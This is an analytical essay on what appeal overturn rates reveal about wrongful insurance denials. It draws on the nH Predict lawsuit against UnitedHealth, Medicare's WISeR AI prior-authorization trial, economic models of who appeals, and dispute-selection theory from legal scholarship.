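In 2023 a UnitedHealth spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, which it bases on CMS criteria and the terms of the member's plan. The company's lawyers also said that physician medical directors made the disputed decisions, in the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing on how the case should proceed.

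If that is right, the overturn rate measures the physicians' work. That would help the company little, since Becker's reports that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials in June 2024. Either its physicians repeatedly refused admissions that the company approved on review, or the company conceded appeals for reasons unrelated to the first decision.

The court may never need to settle how accurate nH Predict is. In February 2025 it dismissed five of the seven claims and let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. It left open whether UnitedHealthcare kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. Accuracy doesn't determine whether a company kept that promise, since an algorithm could be accurate and doctors could be careless. The plaintiffs' main theory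 of damages, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), is that members paid too much in premiums for a review process they didn't get. That theory doesn't obviously depend on how many denials were wrong.

The case was still in the evidence-gathering stage in the autumn of 2026. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to seek class certification and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. At a hearing on September 1, the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. She also moved the plaintiffs' expert deadline to October 14 and told both sides to propose new dates for the rest (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota,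 2026), so the trial may well come later. Three days afterwards, the company filed its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), denying any liability.

### Attributing reversals to software

The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of denials made with naviHealth's algorithm are overturned on appeal. Federal investigators later found that 97% of naviHealth's appealed nursing facility denials were overturned, but that figure doesn't confirm the plaintiffs' claim about the algorithm.

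The inspector general's office compared organisations, so its comparison can't isolate the effect of software. naviHealth has its own nurses, doctors, training and targets as well as its own software, and any of these could raise its denial rate. The investigators also had no comparison group of decisions made without software, because insurers that process requests in-house may use their own tools. UnitedHealthcare, for example, approved machine-assisted prior authorization in 2021.

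The contractors may also have reviewed requests from different kinds of patients. In the same study, insurers and contractors denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests from everyone else. The overall rate of 12% implies that nursing home residents made about 3% of the requests. If a contractor denied each group's requests at these average rates but got 10% of its requests from nursing home residents, it would deny about 14% overall (0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 11%), the same as naviHealth. Nothing published suggests that naviHealth had this mix of patients, but the three-point gap between naviHealth and insurers' in-house reviewers is small enough that one difference in patients could produce it.

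The overturn rate is also hard to interpret because the insurer decides the appeal. UnitedHealth conceded all but 3 in 1,000 nursing facility appeals, and KFF notes that insurers may prefer to give way than let a case go to the independent review entity. Whatever the motive, an overturn rate that high is little help in comparing the quality of different sets of denials.

The investigators counted refusals to admit a patient to a facility, but nH Predict mainly forecasts how long a patient will need to stay. An algorithm could predict lengths of stay badly without affecting admissions. Some evidence does link the tool to admission decisions. In the Senate investigators' sample case, a coordinator used it to work out where the patient should recover, and the plaintiffs' amended complaint alleges that it recommends denial when it predicts no need for post-acute care. Even if both accounts are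 accurate, they don't show how many of the June 2024 denials followed such a recommendation, or how many of those a reviewer would have issued anyway.

ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's account of the case, reports that the court cited the Senate finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the algorithm nH Predict in 2019. This is the most suggestive evidence so far that something about the arrangement increased denials, but it doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect. The company started using the contractor and the algorithm together, the pandemic soon changed who was in hospital, and the company introduced other automation in the same period. New staff following new instructions could account for most of the increase.

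For the broad question of whether an insurer's whole system departs from Medicare's rules, it matters little whether an algorithm or a person made the mistake. A patient wrongly refused a nursing stay is no better off if it was a person. The cause does matter for the remedy, since withdrawing an algorithm will do little good if the denials come from a target set for staff, and retraining reviewers will do little if they never get to disagree with the algorithm.

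### Records that would isolate the algorithm's part

A regulator would need a record of each request, including those the insurer approved. The record would have to include the software's output and version, the time a reviewer saw the output, and the reviewer's decision. It would also need the patient's condition and the evidence on file at that time, so that an analyst could compare similar cases. For length-of-stay forecasts, the important detail is the gap between the predicted discharge date and the date coverage ended. If many stays ended exactly on the predicted day, including those of patients whose notes showed slower recovery than expected, that would be good evidence that staff were following the forecast. Agreement alone would be weaker evidence, because an accurate forecast and an independent reviewer would often agree too.

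The cleanest test would hide the software's output from reviewers for a random set of requests. The numbers below are invented to show a possible result.

| Reviewers' view of the output | Requests | Denials | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,000 | 140 | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| Hidden | 1,000 | 110 | 20 | 19 | 95% |

Because requests were assigned to the rows at random, the software's output would be the most likely cause of the 30 extra denials, allowing for sampling error. Anyone looking only at overturn rates would conclude that the software had made almost no difference. Experts would still have to read the files to find out whether the extra denials were wrong or whether reviewers without the software had approved too many requests.

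No insurer has published such a test, and the lawsuit may be the best chance of seeing something close to the underlying records. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents analysing nH Predict, its policies and training materials, and performance reviews and pay data for the coordinators and medical directors who work on post-acute claims. Some of these records go back to January 2017, before the tool was in use, because the court wanted a baseline. The company must also identify the staff who helped deny coverage to 300 potential class members. Lawyers could then ask them what they saw on the screen and whether they felt free to depart from it. The documents will not be public, so outsiders will learn only what appears in court filings or at trial.

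HHS OIG recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor's name, but CMS has neither explicitly agreed to do this nor done it. CMS is piloting service-level reporting and expects to make it compulsory from 2027, although KFF thinks the data are still several years away. If the data named the contractor, anyone could repeat the naviHealth comparison every year and adjust it for the insurer and the service. They could not separate the effect of the contractor's software from that of its staff unless CMS also asked what software each reviewer used.

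### WISeR, Medicare's own trial

In January 2026, traditional Medicare began an experiment that requires AI-assisted prior authorization for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model covers services that the administration considers prone to fraud or misuse.

Evidence on how decisions in Medicare's AI experiment have turned out comes mostly from complaints and internal records. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who had been getting spinal injections for back pain every quarter for several years. In February he drove two and a half hours to his clinic and learned that he now needed approval. He got the injection about a month later, after a second round trip. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose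 More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports delays, denials, operational chaos and accounts of harm to patients, based on documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the government to obtain.

These reports justify a closer look, but individual cases can't establish denial, appeal or overturn rates. Appeal records would also omit some of the burden. Curry waited a month and spent ten hours traveling, but if the program approved his request the first time a reviewer saw it, he had no denial to appeal.

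WISeR is in one way easier to study than the Medicare Advantage records, because it started on a known date and in only six states. Researchers can compare the same 13 services in those states and in others, before and after January 2026. This would measure the effect of AI-assisted prior authorization against little or no prior authorization. To isolate the AI's effect, CMS would have to send some of the requests in the six states to reviewers working without it.

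## Who appeals, and how does that change the overturn rate?

Patients and providers appealed 36% of the long-term care hospital denials in June 2024, but only about 0.3% of the in-network claims that HealthCare.gov insurers denied that year. If appealed denials were a random sample of all denials, and reviewers made no mistakes, the overturn rate would equal the wrongful denial rate. They are unlikely to be, because appealing takes effort and people mostly do it when they expect it to help.

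### The decision to appeal

Suppose a patient believes she has a probability p of winning. A win is worth V to her, in money and health, and the appeal costs her c in time, worry and fees. In the simplest economic model she appeals when

p × V > c, or equivalently p > c/V

She will appeal only if her chance of success is above c/V. If she faces a $200 laboratory bill and values the afternoon an appeal would take at $120, she needs a better than 60% chance. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing facility stay in 2023, according to Medicare Payment Advisory Commission figures cited by KFF. A patient who would otherwise pay that herself should appeal at any chance above 3%, even if the appeal costs her $480.

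In a hypothetical set of 1,000 denials, 100 have a 90% chance of being overturned on appeal, another 100 have a 50% chance, and the other 800 have a 10% chance. The results below assume that all the patients know their chances and have the same c/V.

| Chance needed to appeal (c/V) | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 30% | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 220 | 22% |

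The insurer's first decisions are identical in every row. When appealing is a lot of trouble relative to the stakes, people with weak cases stay out, and most of the few appeals succeed. With a 30% threshold, the overturn rate is 70%, but the 800 people who didn't appeal would have won only 10% of the time. A regulator who makes appeals easier should therefore expect the overturn rate to fall, and shouldn't conclude from this that insurers' decisions have improved.

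### Why people with good cases stay out

Real patients don't know their chances this precisely, and many of their reasons for not appealing have little to do with the strength of their case. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports on a 2025 survey that included 4,589 privately insured adults under 65. About half of those who reported a denial in their household had appealed. Many of the others thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted they had the right to appeal, or didn't know whom to contact.

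(Half is far more than the rates in insurers' own records. People probably remember the denials they fought, and some may have counted a phone call to the insurer as an appeal.)

The belief that an appeal is futile is harder to interpret, since some people hold it because their case is weak and others are mistaken about their chances. In a national survey of 1,340 adults, *Rationing by Inconvenience* (Yaver, 2024) found that people who underestimated how often patients win were less likely to appeal their own denials. In the model, their p is too low, so they give up on appeals that would have been worth making.

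Illness can make appealing hardest for the people with the strongest claims. A patient who needs intensive therapy after a stroke may be unable to read the denial letter or answer it. Urgency can make people more or less likely to appeal, because it raises the value of getting care now but lowers the value of winning later. Nearly 80% of the Commonwealth Fund's respondents who had a decision on a prior authorization appeal had waited at least two weeks for it, and a family may have made other arrangements by then.

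If an appeal takes $60 worth of effort, nobody will file one to recover $40, even if they are certain to win. An insurer could therefore make the same obvious $40 mistake thousands of times without facing an appeal. Help from a doctor or hospital makes appeals more likely because it reduces the patient's effort and usually improves her chances of winning. Its effect on the overturn rate depends on whether providers help everyone or only patients they think will win.

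### The odds formula

The effect of all these influences on the overturn rate depends on one number, k, which is the appeal rate among wrongly denied people divided by the rate among rightly denied people.

Write w for the wrongful denial rate (W/D) and v for the overturn rate (R/A). Let a₁ be the share of wrongful denials that people appeal, and a₀ the share of rightful denials that they appeal. Out of all denials, a fraction a₁ × w are wrongful and appealed, and a fraction a₀ × (1 − w) are rightful and appealed. If review is accurate, reviewers reverse every wrongful denial that reaches them and uphold every rightful one. Dividing reversals by upheld denials gives

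v / (1 − v) = (a₁ × w) / (a₀ × (1 − w)) = k × w / (1 − w), where k = a₁ / a₀

A probability divided by its complement is called the odds, so an 80% chance is odds of 4. In words, the odds of reversal among appeals equal k times the odds of error among all denials. Solving for the wrongful denial rate gives

w = v / (v + k × (1 − v))

In 2024, KFF found an appeal rate of 11.5% and an overturn rate of 80.7%, or odds of about 4.2 to 1. The table shows what different values of k would imply. The last two columns give the appeal rates needed to produce both of KFF's figures.

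| k | Wrongful denial rate | Appeal rate, wrongly denied | Appeal rate, rightly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 10% | 21% |
| 1 | 80.7% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 68% | 14% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 46% | 20% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 29% | 31% | 3.1% |
| 28 | 13% | 71% | 2.6% |

The same overturn rate could come from a program in which four in five denials are wrong (k = 1) or one in which about one in eight are wrong (k = 28). Both extremes are hard to believe. If k were 1, the merits of a case would have no influence on whether anyone appealed. If k were 28, 71% of wrongly denied patients would appeal, which seems too high given how many people doubt their rights or can't find out whom to call. Values from 2 to 10 seem more plausible, but they still leave the wrongful denial rate anywhere from 29% to 68%.

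k could also be below 1 if wrongly denied patients are the least able to appeal. The overturn rate would then understate the share of denials that were wrong.

Ranking insurers by overturn rate may put them in the wrong order, because wrongful denials can be more concentrated among appeals at one insurer than at another. Suppose 10% of one insurer's denials are wrongful, and those are 30 times as likely to be appealed as its correct denials, perhaps because local hospitals pick out strong cases and pursue them. Its overturn rate will be 77%. If 30% of another insurer's denials are wrongful but they are only 5 times as likely to be appealed, its overturn rate will be 68%. These figures assume accurate review, so reversals that only reflect missing paperwork would change them.

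### Priest and Klein's theory of disputes

Legal scholars found the same problem in court records. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) argued that lawsuits that go to trial are not a representative sample of all disputes, because the two sides settle most of them. They also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of trials whether or not the law favours them.

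Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the reasoning. A trial costs both sides more than a settlement, so they go to trial only if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

Pp − Pd > (C − S) / J

Here Pp and Pd are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the sum in dispute. If a trial would cost $20,000 more than settling a $100,000 dispute, the estimates must differ by more than 20 percentage points for the case to go to trial.

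Differences that large mostly arise in close cases. Each side estimates, with some error, how far the defendant's conduct was above or below the legal standard. Suppose the defendant's estimate is more favourable to itself than the plaintiff's by one standard deviation of that error. If the plaintiff thinks the conduct was exactly at the standard, she puts her chances of winning at 50% and the defendant puts them at 16%, so they go to trial. If she thinks it was two standard deviations above the standard, she puts her chances at 2.2% and the defendant puts them at 0.1%, so they settle. Because clear cases settle, the cases left for trial lie close to the standard, about equally on either side. As both sides' predictions become more accurate, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50%.

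If the same process governed insurance appeals, the overturn rate would contain almost no information about the quality of an insurer's decisions. But appeals to a Medicare Advantage plan don't meet the theory's conditions. The most important difference is that clear errors stay in the count. A defendant who is sure to lose in court settles, so the case never enters the trial statistics. When a plan gives way on a clear error after a patient appeals, the case is recorded as an overturned denial, which raises the overturn rate.

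The theory also requires that both sides can predict the outcome and have equal stakes. Many patients know little about coverage rules, and a patient's recovery may be at stake. The plan could lose the price of the care and perhaps part of its star rating, Medicare's published quality score, which KFF notes can suffer if the independent review entity disagrees with the plan. Priest and Klein expected the side with more to lose to win more than half the time, so an 81% overturn rate would not by itself refute them. But they were describing court judgments, and at this level of appeal the plan itself decides the case.

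Even for courts, nearly all studies find win rates other than the predicted 50%. Priest and Klein took the settlement rate to be about 99% because only 1% of cases went to trial. Later research put it nearer two-thirds in the United States, since judges dispose of many cases on motions, and often at 20% or lower elsewhere. The best evidence for the theory is in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1995), which found win rates close to 50% where trials were rare and far from 50% where they were common.

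The more basic claim, that tried cases are unusual, has held up well, though the direction of selection varies. Klerman and Lee consider a study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello perhaps the best test, because experts reviewed medical malpractice files whether or not the claim had settled. Claims involving a real medical error went to trial 10% of the time, and claims without one 23% of the time. Defendants tended to settle the claims they deserved to lose, so the equivalent of k for trials was about 0.4. In New York City contingent-fee cases, however, Klerman and Lee found with Eric Helland that the expected value of a trial award almost matched the typical settlement, which suggests little or no selection. Because selection varies this much, the intuition that strong cases come forward doesn't justify assuming a value of k for insurance appeals.

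### Can selected cases still be informative?

Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, disputed Priest and Klein's conclusion that nothing about the law or the courts can be inferred from win rates. They argued that selection dampens changes in the win rate but does not remove them, both in Priest and Klein's own model and in models where one side knows more than the other. The only direct test they know of, by Peter Siegelman and John Donohue, supports them. Siegelman and Donohue expected people who lose their jobs in a recession to bring weaker discrimination claims, because they have fewer prospects of new work, and found that plaintiffs' win rate fell in recessions.

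Gelbach (2016) calls Klerman and Lee's position unduly optimistic. In his analysis, any win rate is possible, even when plaintiffs' and defendants' beliefs are highly accurate and have the same distribution across cases.

Under the odds formula, if k stays at 10 while a plan's wrongful denial rate rises from 20% to 30%, the overturn rate rises from 71% to 81%, correctly indicating that the plan's decisions have got worse. But if k falls from 10 to about 6 over the same period, the overturn rate stays at 71%. Klerman and Lee's argument is therefore most useful where there is some reason to think k has been stable, for instance within one plan over a short period with no change in its letters, its members or the services it reviews. It is much weaker for comparing Medicare Advantage with the Marketplace.

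### Income, race, education and health

Studies of who contests denials suggest what k depends on. Michal Horný and colleagues examined 51,299 denied claims from privately insured adults between 2017 and 2019. According to UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*, patients with household incomes below $50,000, and their providers, were less likely to contest a denial and less likely to win if they did. OR Manager (2025), in *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows*, reports that the share overturned was about 48% for these households and 52% for those with incomes above $100,000.

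Patients from racial and ethnic minorities were also generally less likely than white patients to contest denials, but they won more often when they did. The simple model predicts this combination. If appealing is harder for one group, its members appeal only when they have a better chance of winning, so they bring fewer but stronger cases. The researchers similarly suggest that some minority patients may have contested only denials that were unmistakably wrong.

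The results for income don't fit that explanation, since poorer patients contested denials less often and also won less often. Perhaps their clinics had fewer staff to write good resubmissions, so sound claims failed. Whatever the reason, a lower overturn rate among poorer patients isn't evidence that insurers' initial decisions about them were more accurate.

Yaver likewise found that less affluent people appealed less. People in worse health and Black patients on Medicaid were less likely to win their appeals. If sick patients lose because they can't gather the evidence, reviewers are upholding some wrongful denials, and the odds formula will give too low a figure for that group.

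Education had no detectable association with contesting a denial or with winning in Horný's data, but it was associated with being denied in the first place. Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024), in *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, found that insurers denied 1.79% of claims from people with a high school education or less and 1.14% of claims from college graduates. The gap by income was wider, with denial rates of 2.11% for households under $30,000 and 1.02% for those at $100,000 or more. Poorer households thus had about twice the denial rate and were less likely to contest a denial, so they account for a disproportionate share of uncontested denials.

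### Doctors and hospitals

In many cases, the patient isn't the one who decides to appeal. HHS OIG counts patients and their providers together in its 18% appeal rate for nursing facility denials, and Horný's team could not tell who had started each challenge. In *Health Insurance Claim Denials*, Horný and Hoagland (2026) explain that providers have good reason to resubmit denied claims because they would much rather collect from one insurer than from many patients. But many providers lack the staff to do so, and more than two-thirds of denied claims are never resubmitted, according to a 2018 article that Horný and Hoagland cite.

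A hospital billing office sees thousands of denials and learns which ones insurers will reverse. Its estimate of p should be far better than a patient's, and each further appeal costs it little. k will be high if the office appeals only likely winners, and close to 1 if it routinely appeals everything. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, a study of lawsuits by Eisenberg and Farber, assumes that litigation costs vary more among individuals than among companies. If appeals are similar, patients' decisions to appeal will depend more on their temperament and circumstances, and providers' decisions more on the merits of the case and the money involved.

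Appeals that come mainly from patients and families can have very different results. *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?* (Deardorff, Tominaga and colleagues, 2026) followed 453 admissions to one California nursing facility. Forty-seven patients appealed their planned discharge date, and 11 (23%) won. Staff notes recorded a patient's or family's worry about going home in 28 cases and a clinician's concern in four. In the federal data, by comparison, plans overturned 95% of appealed refusals to admit patients to nursing facilities.

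Doctors' support may not explain the whole difference. The discharge appeals went to an outside reviewer and concerned the end of a stay, and in traditional Medicare, which covered 20 of the 47 patients, the facility itself usually sets the end date. Only one of the four patients with a clinician's concern on file won. The study suggests another way that selection might work. Facility clinicians can sometimes persuade an insurer to extend a stay by talking to it directly, without an appeal. If they do this for the patients with the clearest need, the remaining appeals will be weaker, much as settlements remove clear cases from trials.

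### Appeals written with AI

AI tools that write appeal letters may be changing who appeals. Generative AI can draft a letter from a patient's medical information, plan documents and clinical guidelines, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, and some services do this for free. The company Claimable uses a language model trained on insurance law, legal precedents and medical literature, and also sends the letter to the insurer, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* says such tools produce detailed letters in a fraction of the time a person would need.

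In the model, these tools lower c, so more people with weaker cases or less at stake appeal. Suppose 13% of denials are wrongful and k is 28, which makes the overturn rate 81%. If easier letter-writing raises appeals most among the rightly denied and k falls to 10, the overturn rate will drop to 60% even though the insurer's first decisions haven't changed. Over the same period, more wrongly denied patients might get their care.

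Better appeal letters could also raise the overturn rate by winning sound cases that would have failed for lack of a clear argument. They may even win some cases that should lose. The net effect will differ between groups because the early adopters include younger adults who already ask chatbots about their health, according to Business Report's *Turning the tables*. Most Medicare Advantage members, by contrast, are 65 or over.

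Meanwhile, Horný and Hoagland point out that automation has made it much cheaper for insurers to issue a denial and reverse it later, which could lead them to deny more borderline claims. A trend in overturn rates from these years will mix the effects of both kinds of software.

### Two patterns in the Medicare Advantage records

Among the three types of post-hospital care, those with higher appeal rates have lower overturn rates. The payment figures in this table are traditional Medicare averages for 2023.

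| Setting | Average payment per stay | Appeal rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 18% | 95% |

The choice model predicts this because the more a stay is worth, the smaller the chance of success that justifies an appeal, so more people appeal and more of them have weak cases.

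However, selection is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The odds of reversal were 19 for nursing facilities and 0.56 for long-term care hospitals, a ratio of about 34. If review was accurate and the wrongful denial rate was the same in both settings, k must have been 34 times as high for nursing facilities. If k was 1 for long-term care hospitals, 48% of wrongly denied nursing facility patients would have appealed, compared with 1.4% of rightly denied ones. The stakes differed by less than three to one, which seems too little to produce such a contrast. Wrongful denials may have been a larger share of the nursing facility denials. Plans may also have conceded those appeals more readily because the stays were cheaper to grant.

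Comparing insurers can give the opposite pattern. In 2024, CVS's appeal rate was 19.9% and Kaiser's was 1.6%. CVS also had the higher overturn rate, since Kaiser's 51.0% was the lowest of any large insurer. If CVS differed only in being easier for members to appeal to, its overturn rate should have been lower. The invented figures below, for 1,000 denials each, show what else could raise both rates.

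| Situation | Wrongful denials | Appeal rate, wrongly denied | Appeal rate, rightly denied | Overall appeal rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 50% | 5% | 14.0% | 71% |
| Appeals become easier for everyone | 200 | 60% | 20% | 28.0% | 43% |
| Doctors support more of the wrongly denied | 200 | 80% | 5% | 20.0% | 80% |
| The plan makes more errors | 300 | 50% | 5% | 18.5% | 81% |

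More support from doctors and more errors by the plan produce nearly the same appeal record, even though the support helps patients and the errors harm them. A difference in either could explain the gap between Kaiser and CVS. Kaiser's affiliated doctors may settle so many disagreements early that few wrongful denials remain to appeal. Or they may be more reluctant than independent doctors to help a patient challenge the plan, in which case Kaiser's wrongful denials would mostly go unappealed.

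## Does a reversal mean that the first decision was wrong?

The odds formula assumes that appeal reviewers are always right. In practice, they sometimes reverse sound decisions and uphold bad ones, and the usual counts of appeals don't show how often either happens.

### Right decisions that reviewers reverse

New evidence is the most familiar cause of a reversal, as when proof of a referral arrives only with the appeal. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, treats the second ruling in such a case as a new decision, not a correction of the old one.

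The patient's condition may also have changed by the time of the appeal. A stroke patient may be too weak for intensive therapy when her health plan refuses to cover a stay in a rehabilitation hospital, but strong enough ten days later. If a reviewer approves the stay then, both decisions can be correct.

Some organisations apply a more lenient standard on appeal. A platform might remove a post when its software estimates more than a 60% chance that it breaks the rules, but keep it down after an appeal only if a moderator is at least 80% sure. If the software and the moderator both put the chance at 70%, the platform will remove the post and then restore it, and both decisions will have followed its policy.

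A plan may also reverse a denial to save money. If it costs the plan $200 in doctor's time and paperwork to defend each denial, then defending the denial of a $112 walker costs more than paying for the walker, even if the denial was correct.

Finally, appeal reviewers make mistakes. The effect of these mistakes depends on which cases people appeal. The table below assumes that reviewers decide 90% of cases correctly, whether the denial was right or wrong. The last column is the false-reversal share, ε.

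| Wrongful denials per 1,000 appeals | Wrongful denials reversed | Rightful denials reversed | Overturn rate | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 18% | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| 800 | 720 | 20 | 74% | 3% |

The same reviewers produce an ε of 50% when most appeals are weak and 3% when most are strong, so honest mistakes by reviewers are unlikely to explain much of a very high overturn rate. With these reviewers, the overturn rate could not exceed 90% even if every appealed denial was wrongful. When plans reverse 95% of appealed nursing facility denials, either their reviewers hardly ever miss a wrongful denial or the plans are conceding cases for other reasons.

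### Wrong decisions that reviewers uphold

A reviewer who shares the system's misreading of a rule will repeat its error. In its 2022 audit, HHS OIG describes a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome whose plan refused a walker because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, and the plan's criteria allowed only one such device in that period. Medicare's rule on walkers had no such limit, and the auditors' doctors concluded that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. A second reviewer who applied the plan's criteria would have upheld the denial, and the appeal record would have shown the denial as correct.

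Agarwal and colleagues point out that a misreading of a policy is hard to notice when the software, the appeal reviewers and the internal auditors all share it. Successful appeals then become rarer and the audited accuracy rate goes up.

There is some evidence that second reviewers at health plans do overturn first decisions. HHS OIG sampled prior authorization denials and found that some of the denied requests met Medicare's rules. Plans reversed every one of these denials that someone appealed. In one reversed case, a plan had refused a follow-up MRI because the patient's adrenal lesion was smaller than 2 cm, a restriction that Medicare doesn't impose. But few of the sampled denials were both wrongful and appealed, so this is weak evidence about how often plans uphold bad decisions.

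Outside reviews of online platforms' decisions are less reassuring. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute with a platform to an independent settlement body. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures for the first half of 2025, when these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The users who do this are a small and unusual group, so the figure can't be applied to all the complaints that platforms reject. But it does indicate that platforms had stood by many decisions that an outsider thought wrong.

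Reviewers who defer to software could have the same effect as a shared misreading. A reviewer who sees a predicted discharge date before reading the therapist's notes may look for reasons to agree with it. Hiding the prediction from reviewers in a random half of appeals would test for this, and the same method would work for first decisions.

A reviewer may also uphold a wrong decision on appeal because nobody has sent the notes that were missing from the file the first time. Poor denial letters make this more likely. In 2015, CMS cited 45% of audited Medicare Advantage contracts for denial letters with incomplete or incorrect information. HHS OIG warned that such letters could prevent patients and providers from filing a successful appeal.

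### The dispute over missing paperwork

Insurers told HHS OIG that some of the requests they refused lacked the documentation to support approval. If most overturned refusals were due to missing paperwork, an overturn rate of 81% reflects how doctors prepare requests more than how plans judge them.

The auditors' doctors checked this explanation against the files and found that, in some cases, the existing records were enough. One plan refused a $3,674 request for Botox to treat incontinence, saying it lacked information about the patient's earlier use of the drug, but the original request had included those records. Another plan refused a new scan for a 68-year-old smoker with a history of lung nodules after the results it had asked for, from an earlier chest X-ray and CT scan, did not arrive within a week. The auditors judged those results unnecessary.

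One plan refused a CT scan of the chest and pelvis for a patient with endometrial cancer. Her doctor sent more information and appealed, and the plan approved the scan five weeks after the original request. The auditors' doctors decided that the original request had contained enough to show that she needed the scan. Anyone sorting appeals by whether new documents came in would miss the plan's error, because they would attribute the reversal to missing paperwork.

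Payment disputes can be misleading in the same way. A plan refused to pay for a 74-year-old man's radiation therapy because it found no prior authorization for the date of service. The provider sent a screenshot of the authorization, and the plan paid. The screenshot was new to the dispute, but the plan had issued the authorization itself, and its software had failed to recognise the dates that the authorization covered.

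These cases show that a reversal after new documents is not always the provider's fault, but they don't show how often the plan is at fault. HHS OIG lists unnecessary requests for documents as a common cause of the wrongful prior authorization denials it found, but its sample was too small to estimate a rate. It also examined the causes of wrongful denials, so it did not count the authorization requests that plans rightly refused because a document was missing. The insurers' explanation may hold for a large share of reversals. Testing it requires checking whether each denial was right without the new documents.

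### When a missing document is the system's fault

Even if a required document was missing, the plan may be partly responsible, because a decision can be correct given the evidence on file and still come from a system that gathers evidence badly.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a legal "duty to assist", so it must make reasonable efforts to help veterans obtain evidence such as medical records. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists failures of this duty among the reasons that a court may send a case back. If the VA refuses a claim for lack of hospital records that it never requested, the refusal can be legally wrong even though it fits the evidence on file.

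Veterans can ask the VA to reconsider a decision by filing a supplemental claim with new evidence. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, an analysis by a firm that represents veterans, counts 685,669 of these claims in fiscal year 2025, and roughly half brought at least partial relief. Lawyers generally can't take part until the VA has made its first decision, so veterans and the agency assemble the original file without them. Some of the successful claims must involve records that the VA should have found, while others will involve evidence that did not yet exist, such as a later medical opinion, and a count of successes doesn't separate the two.

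It seems fair to blame the system if the health plan already held the missing document, could have found it with a routine search, or never explained what was missing. A plan that paid for a patient's X-ray last month should not refuse an MRI for lack of proof that she had the X-ray. The provider is more clearly at fault if the plan asked for a specific record that the rules required, allowed reasonable time and got no answer. Plans would object to a broader duty to find records because doctors hold most of them, and looking for every missing record would delay decisions for everyone. That is a good reason to limit the duty, but a plan whose requests for documents regularly go unanswered still deserves scrutiny.

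### An experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

All of this assumes that an expert can say whether the first decision was right. A natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals suggests that two sets of experts can read the same decisions and disagree about most of them. The Board hears veterans' appeals against VA decisions, usually about disability compensation. A veteran who loses there can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The court most often remands the case, which means sending it back for the Board to decide again.

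The Board's judges are human, but interpreting their reversals poses the same problem as it does for software. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. During those years, the Board randomly selected 5–10% of draft opinions for review by a team of staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge so the judge could correct the draft. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been alike on average, and any later difference between them would be the effect of the review.

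The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court remanded their cases. The estimates were precise, and there were enough cases to detect a useful improvement if there had been one.

One reason is that the attorneys objected to very little. The Board reported accuracy rates of 91–95%, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). At those rates, the attorneys found errors in fewer than one draft in ten and could have improved only those. Two of the researchers, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, report in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the attorneys identified defective explanations at one-sixth the rate that the court did in the same decisions. The court reversed or remanded three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the attorneys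 had passed as free of error.

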